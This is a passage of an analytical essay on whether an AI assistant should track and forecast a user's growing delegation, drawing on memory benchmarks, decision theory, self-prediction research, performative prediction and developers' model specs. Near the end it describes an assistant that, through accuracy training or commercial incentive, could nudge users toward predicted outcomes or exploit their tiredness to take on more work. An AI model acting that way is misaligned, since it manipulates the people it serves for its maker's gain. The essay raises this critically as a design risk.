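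Even a complete record of one person would need interpretation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats an increase in advice seeking as a change in use, not as a bad outcome in itself. It says researchers should specify in advance what would count as harm and why, and should not treat automated labels as diagnoses. A detector of harmful delegation therefore needs a definition of "harmful" before anyone can count its false alarms.

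### Reading too much into a profile

If the assistant concludes that Dana is drifting and saves a note about it, the note could affect unrelated conversations, because current systems are poor at ignoring a user's profile when it isn't relevant.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test questions to measure how often assistants overuse what they remember. The paper combines six models with four memory systems, and every combination it reports scored worse than the same model without memory, by 26.2% to 61.1%. The memory systems returned stored entries even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question. More elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than simple search.

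Part of this gap is built into the comparison, since a model with no memory can't bring up an irrelevant memory. But memory also made models agree with false statements. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 on resisting factual errors related to the user's profile without memory, and between 38 and 44 with it. Its score for rejecting invented memories fell from 68 to below 27. If Dana wrongly said that she had always planned to hand over her pricing, an assistant with this weakness might confirm it, and the record would then contain a plan that never existed.

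The models also struggled when they had to judge only whether a stored preference mattered. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), people recognised when a preference should be ignored 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for four models. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models did worse. That is true of the three larger models, among which GPT-5 scored lowest at 12%, but the smallest model scored 6%. Newer models may do better, though *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) still calls over-personalisation a central challenge.

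One false alarm about Dana could lead to more. If the assistant reads in the note that she tends to hand over her decisions, it may take "what would you charge for this?" as another handover when she only wanted a second opinion. Next month's check would then count that request as new evidence. Because the errors would no longer be independent, waiting for two flags in a row would do little to prevent false alarms.

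Some fixes help. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories by area of life before giving them to the model, and their best method reduced leakage from one area to another by 8.8% on average. Feng and colleagues had the model first work out what the user probably meant, which resolved about 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant. As a simpler precaution, Dana's assistant could store the monthly counts and leave the conclusion out of her profile.

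### What each error costs

Whether a warning that is right 14% of the time is worth giving depends on the costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the loss that a correct warning would prevent. If *P* is the probability that the warning is right, warning costs less on average than staying silent when

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the example, the detector gives 98 false warnings for every 16 correct ones. It is therefore worth using if a missed trend is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm.

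Suppose a false alarm takes Dana five minutes to read, and a correct warning saves her two working days of untangling her prices. She should then want a warning whenever the probability that it is correct is above about 0.5%. But if a false alarm makes her take back work that the assistant was doing well, and she loses ten hours as a result, the probability has to be above about 38%, and a warning at 14% does more harm than good. Both thresholds assume that she acts on a correct warning. If she had planned the handover all along, even an accurate report of the trend would save her no time.

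Some harms are harder to express in hours. After repeated false alarms, people learn to ignore the next one, and a principal may resent being watched or told how to run a business. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that people can find even ordinary uses of their personal information distracting or intrusive. If the assistant misses a trend, Dana may lose her bookkeeper, or her own feel for what a menu should cost, and neither is easy to get back. The miss may also do almost no harm, if she notices the trend herself a month later and changes her habits.

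The form of the warning changes *F* more than anything else the designer controls. In breast screening, 9.0% of digital mammograms led to a false recall, but only 1.2% led to a false recommendation for a biopsy, because further imaging cleared most of the women first. An assistant could similarly start with a quick check, such as whether bookings had risen or the same thing had happened last summer, before saying anything to Dana. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm, without first sorting them by predicted risk. The equivalent for delegation would be to show every principal their monthly totals. This would avoid singling anyone out by mistake, but a principal too busy to notice the trend might not read the totals either.

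## Asking the principal, and how a forecast changes behaviour

Dana knows things about her business that aren't in any log, so the obvious way to learn them is to ask her. One question could settle points that years of better records would leave open. But people are often wrong about what they will do, and asking Dana where her delegation is heading, or telling her the assistant's forecast, may change how she delegates.

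### What a question can reveal

| Question for Dana | What the answer supplies | How well she can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Which other AI tools did you use in the first month, and for how much? | The visible fraction | Well, since she can check her accounts |
| How many jobs did you have in total? | The total number of decisions | Well, from the order book |
| Is this help for the busy season, or do you want to stop doing the work yourself? | Her purpose | Fairly well, if she has one |
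| Which decisions do you want to keep? | The planned end, if there is one | Only if she has thought about it |
| Will you still be setting prices in a year? | A forecast | Poorly |

Rough answers about tools and workload would often be enough. Dana could probably remember roughly how much work she gave to other tools in the first month. If her workload was steady, that estimate could show that her delegation share has risen.

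Asking helps even more with purpose, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants. Dana's answer can be informative even if she has no plan to report. If she says she has never thought about which decisions to keep, a planned handover becomes much less likely.

The assistant first has to notice that there is something to ask. *π-BENCH* (2026) tested this with five simulated professionals, each of whom brought an assistant 20 tasks over a series of sessions. Every task came with needs that the user had not stated, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. For 67% of these needs, GPT-5.4, the best model tested, either met the need without help or asked a question that revealed it. The simulated user had to volunteer the rest. Newer models may do better. However, these needs all affected the task at hand, while Dana's long-term plans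 may not affect this week's menu, so even an assistant that asked good questions about the menu might never ask about those plans.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes time and attention, and an assistant that asked about everything would be no help. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory: ask only if the answer should improve the result by more than the question costs the user. In symbols, for a question *q* with cost *c*,

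VoI(*q*) = (expected value of acting after the answer) − (expected value of acting now)

and the assistant asks if VoI(*q*) > *c*. The value of a question depends on how unsure the assistant is and on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

For example, Dana asks for prices for the July menus. The assistant could price only those menus, or it could also build a system that sends quotes without her from now on. If she wants to stop handling pricing permanently and the assistant does only July, she will spend two hours repeating requests. If she wants help only in July and the assistant builds the system, she will spend ten hours sorting out quotes. The assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants the permanent handover.

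Pricing only July has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. Building the system has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7 hours. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should price only July. A fully reliable answer would remove the 36 minutes of expected loss, so a question that takes Dana five minutes is worth asking. If the chance of a permanent handover were 3%, the expected loss would be under four minutes, and the assistant should price the menus without asking.

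Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these probabilities and simulate the likely answers. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A correct guess about an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the patient than about the animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, whereas nobody knows exactly how much of a burden interrupting Dana is. Each task also had a settled right answer, and Dana may not have settled on one.

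Asking also has to be better than acting and letting the user correct the result, a comparison made in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). For an invoice, waiting for a correction is often fine, because Dana will notice a wrong total. But when a delegation drifts, each result may be satisfactory, so she has nothing to correct, and an assistant that relies on corrections will never learn that she dislikes the overall course.

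How much a question burdens the principal also depends on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on office interruptions which found that their timing affects how well people do the task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question about the half-year is rarely urgent, so the assistant can finish the wedding menu first and ask on a quiet day, perhaps alongside the monthly totals.

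### How well people foresee their own conduct

These calculations assume that Dana's answer is right. Psychologists have found that people's intentions affect what they do, but only to a limited extent.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group. In each, the treatment strengthened people's intention to do something, and the researchers then measured whether they did it. Random assignment matters because people who intend to exercise may differ in other ways from people who don't. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person therefore ranked above about 75% of the control group in intention, but above only about 64% in behaviour.

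Intentions had less effect where people had little control over the behaviour and where conditions favoured habits. Both apply to Dana, because a rush of bookings can leave her no choice, and sending the assistant another pricing request can easily become a habit.

An earlier review by Sheeran (2002) found that in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. Those behaviours all take some effort. With delegation, the effort lies in keeping the job, so the pattern may be reversed, though nobody has tested this. If it is, "I'm going to hand over pricing" would be a fairly good guide to what Dana will do, and "I'm going to keep pricing myself" a worse one.

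People also misjudge what they will want. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In their simplest model,

predicted value = (1 − α) × (actual future value) + α × (value in the present mood)

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who assumes that nothing will change. Say that being free of pricing is worth 9 out of 10 to Dana in a frantic July and 3 in a quiet January. If α is 0.5, she will predict in July that it will be worth 6 to her in January. An assistant that asked her in July would hear too much enthusiasm for a permanent handover.

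One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who were likely to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% of those who were hungry when choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Among workers who were likely to be full when it arrived, the figures were 42% and 26%. People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected the choice.

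Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, come closer to the problem of drift. They paid people to go to a gym for a while and asked them to predict how often they would go afterwards. The participants greatly overestimated their attendance. Some did form a habit, but they don't seem to have predicted it. If delegation works the same way, Dana could be honest and thoughtful about her plans and still miss the effect of the habit she is forming.

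A principal may sometimes have no preference for the assistant to predict. An article in Fortune (2021) argues that people often form clear preferences, such as how much extra they would pay for a better-looking toaster, only when they are deciding what to buy. Dana may likewise have no view about who should set prices next year until the assistant asks, and may then work one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

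In the menu calculation, asking Dana can affect the decision only if her answers are right more than 92% of the time. The assistant should build the permanent system only if the chance that she wants it is above 83%. If her answers are right 80% of the time, hearing that she wants it raises the chance from 30% to just 63%. The assistant should then price only July whatever she says, so the question is worth nothing. If her answers are right 95% of the time, the question is worth about 13 minutes, compared with 36 for a perfect answer.

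The assistant should therefore ask mostly about things Dana can know, such as her other tools and her present reasons, and treat her predictions as one more piece of evidence. It could also choose steps that are easy to undo. If undoing the permanent system took one hour instead of ten, a mistaken answer would do much less damage.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Even a neutral question about whether people intend or expect to do something can make them slightly more likely to do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 116 tests of this effect and found an increase of 0.24 standard deviations, with a larger effect for things that were easy to do. Asking Dana whether she expects to hand over her pricing could therefore make her a little more likely to do so.

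A forecast can have a larger effect because it gives her something to accept or resist. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Forecasters normally judge a model by its average error on a fixed set of outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues judge it on the outcomes that arise once people act on its predictions. For a model with settings θ, they call the resulting average error the performative risk:

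PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the error on that case, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases when the model is in use. θ appears twice, so changing the model changes both the forecasts and the behaviour they have to match.

Their example of a biased coin can be adapted to a large group of principals like Dana. Let *f* be the forecast probability that someone in the group will hand over pricing next month, and suppose the forecast influences behaviour so that the true probability is 0.6 + 0.3 × (*f* − 0.5). If the assistant announces 60%, 63% of them do it. If the developer updates the forecast to 63%, the figure becomes 63.9%. Further updates settle at about 64.3%, the only forecast that matches the outcome it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable. They prove that repeated updating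 reaches a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to changes in the model.

The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 75%, which is higher than the stable forecast. At 75%, only 67.5% of people hand over their pricing, so the forecast overstates the probability. But it also pushes people towards one outcome, which makes them easier to predict, and the error falls from about 0.230 at the stable forecast to 0.225. This small gain comes from changing people's behaviour, not from understanding them better. Training an assistant only to make accurate forecasts could therefore teach it to nudge principals towards whatever they were already likely to do.

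People may also resist a forecast. If a higher forecast made a handover less likely, the stable forecast would be below 60%. And if Dana did the opposite of every yes-or-no prediction she heard, none could come true.

How the assistant presents a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Suppose the assistant privately estimates a 60% chance that Dana will hand over her pricing next month. If it warns her, she may decide to keep setting prices herself, and the forecast will look wrong even though it may have been right about what she would have done without the warning. If the assistant instead offers to set the autumn prices, she may agree, which makes the forecast look right even if she would never have thought of handing them over otherwise.

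Neither result shows whether the forecast was any good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people make some predictions to change the outcome, as when a doctor identifies a patient at risk of a disease and tries to prevent it. Such a forecast can succeed by turning out false. But a forecaster can also use this to excuse every failed warning, just as they can by calling a false alarm "early".

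### Withholding forecasts at random

The standard way to separate a forecast's accuracy from its influence is to make the forecast for everyone but reveal it to only some people, chosen at random. The outcomes of those who don't hear it show how accurate it was, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows the effect of hearing it.

An assistant might forecast that each of 400 principals has a 60% chance of handing over pricing within three months, and tell 200 of them. If 120 of the other 200 hand over pricing, the forecast was accurate for people who didn't hear it. If only 80 of those who heard it do, hearing it lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30. A third group could receive an offer of help with pricing instead of the forecast, which would show how much of the forecast's apparent accuracy came from the offer.

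A 20-point fall would not prove that the warning helped, because some people may have abandoned a sensible plan after the warning made it sound bad. The researchers would have to ask both groups some months later whether they were content with how they ran their pricing, and preferably check how well they priced. A warning could also affect later behaviour. If Dana heard a forecast in March, she might watch her habits in June even though the assistant withheld the next one.

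The ethical objection to a trial is that the assistant would knowingly keep quiet while some people headed for an outcome they would hate. In medicine, researchers may withhold a treatment in a trial when experts are uncertain whether it helps. Warnings based on delegation forecasts plausibly meet that standard now, since most of them could be wrong and nobody has measured their effects. Without a trial, the assistant would probably warn nobody, or warn everybody without knowing the effect.

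That defence has limits. The principals should agree in advance to a trial in which the assistant may withhold a forecast. The assistant should always report an urgent danger, such as a payment to a fraudster. The researchers could also delay the forecast for three months instead of withholding it permanently, and stop the trial early if one group did clearly worse. Asking for consent makes the trial less realistic, because people who know that the assistant is forecasting their behaviour may act differently, but secretly experimenting on how people run their businesses would be worse.

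### Who gains from more delegation

The company that makes the assistant usually earns more when customers use it more, so it is not a neutral forecaster. Its own offers can also make a forecast of rising delegation come true. If staff count every accepted offer as a correct prediction of what the customer wanted, they can't distinguish forecasting from selling.

*Steering Fallible Consumers* (2023) analyses companies that use what they know about customers' mistakes to steer those customers. An assistant that could recognise drift would have this kind of knowledge. If it learned that Dana hands over decisions when she is tired, it could use that to save its questions for the morning or to offer to take over more work late on a Friday, and she might thank it for either.

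Developers acknowledge some of this conflict. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and also that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, rules out some sales pressure. In an example reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, ChatGPT must not push a paid plan on someone with little money and modest needs. OpenAI says the Spec also contains commitments about the intent behind its training, which go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

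Such promises are worth having. Outsiders can't check a company's intent by reading conversations, but they could check whether the assistant suggests taking work back as readily as it suggests handing it over. A company could also judge its offers by whether customers still approve of them months later, though that measure is weaker if the customers have forgotten how to do the work.

### What developers ask of their models

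Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal request without deciding for the user. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, tells Claude to consider a principal's immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards, as well as their autonomy and wellbeing. In one of its examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By analogy, Claude could mention to Dana that the requests have moved from invoices to prices without doing anything about it.

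The constitution also tells Claude not to make too many assumptions about what users "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Its test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

That is a sensible test, but its result depends on when the person reflects. In January, Dana might object to losing control of her prices. By December, she might have lost the skill to set them and come to see pricing as the assistant's job, so she might sincerely endorse the arrangement. The drift itself would have changed her answer. To apply the test fairly, an assistant would need a record of what she said in January, and someone would still have to justify giving that earlier view more weight.

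OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, not only their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section, "Consider context carefully", covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people intend and prefer.

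KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several rules relevant to Dana's case. A model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. It should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately. Under these rules, a model should distinguish the note "Dana said she wants to stop pricing by August" from the inference "Dana seems to be giving up pricing", and should not treat the inference as permission to take over more of the job.

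The Spec also offers an alternative to interrupting the user. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Dana's assistant could write, "I've assumed that you only want July priced." She can read that in a few seconds and needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

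Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should help users reflect but not treat its prediction of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Even a 95% forecast that Dana will hand over pricing would not authorise the assistant to start setting prices.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. This seems right for delegation. In one example, an agent with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills has to stop and ask when the bank details change. Few people would disagree, and the agent can spot the problem from a single invoice. In Dana's case no single event shows the problem, and none of these rules settles whether an assistant should look for a trend that nobody asked about. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow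 the Spec.

### Whether to track the course at all

Some people would say that an assistant shouldn't keep track of where Dana's delegation is heading. She runs the firm, and how much of it she hands over is her business. She asked for help with invoices and did not ask for an opinion on how she lives. On this view, the assistant should just do each task well and answer any questions she has about its past work.

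Experienced users have objected even to ordinary memory for similar reasons. The programmer Simon Willison complained that ChatGPT's memory of past chats had added an unwanted sign to a picture and was taking control away from people who choose carefully what a model sees. A writer for Every turned the feature off to get answers based only on the context supplied for each question, and compared it to a music service that recommends children's songs because a six-year-old uses the same account. Tracking could go wrong in the same way if Dana's bookkeeper shares Dana's login, because the assistant may treat them as one person and forecast a course that neither is following.

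This view has considerable merit. The forecasts are unreliable, the records needed to improve them are intrusive, and a warning can lead someone to abandon a plan they had good reasons to follow. An adviser who keeps asking whether you really want what you asked for is also tiresome and a little insulting. The case is even stronger when the adviser's employer profits from the answer.

The main reply is that "unless asked" fails in the cases where tracking would help, because people who are drifting don't know that there is anything to ask about. People who have planned a handover already know where they are going. A product that remembers Dana's preferences and makes each handover easier is also already affecting her course, so its silence isn't neutral. A good human bookkeeper who noticed that she hadn't looked at a quote since March would probably mention it once and then drop the subject.

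The reply supports keeping a simple count that Dana can see and delete, and asking her once whether she wants to hear about changes in it. It falls far short of justifying a standing forecast of her life. If she says no, the assistant should stop there. Many people will click through such a question without reading it, so a yes is weak evidence of consent, and the assistant should make the answer easy to change later.

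Dana could also decide in advance what the assistant should watch for. In a small Model Spec example that Clubic describes, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When they later ask for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT checks once and places the order if they confirm the exception, but it doesn't check when they ask for cupcakes for their child's class. Dana could similarly tell the assistant to check with her before it takes on any new kind of pricing decision. The rule would be her own, so the paternalism objection would be much weaker. But she could still drift by confirming one exception after another, so she should also ask the assistant to tell her how many she has made.
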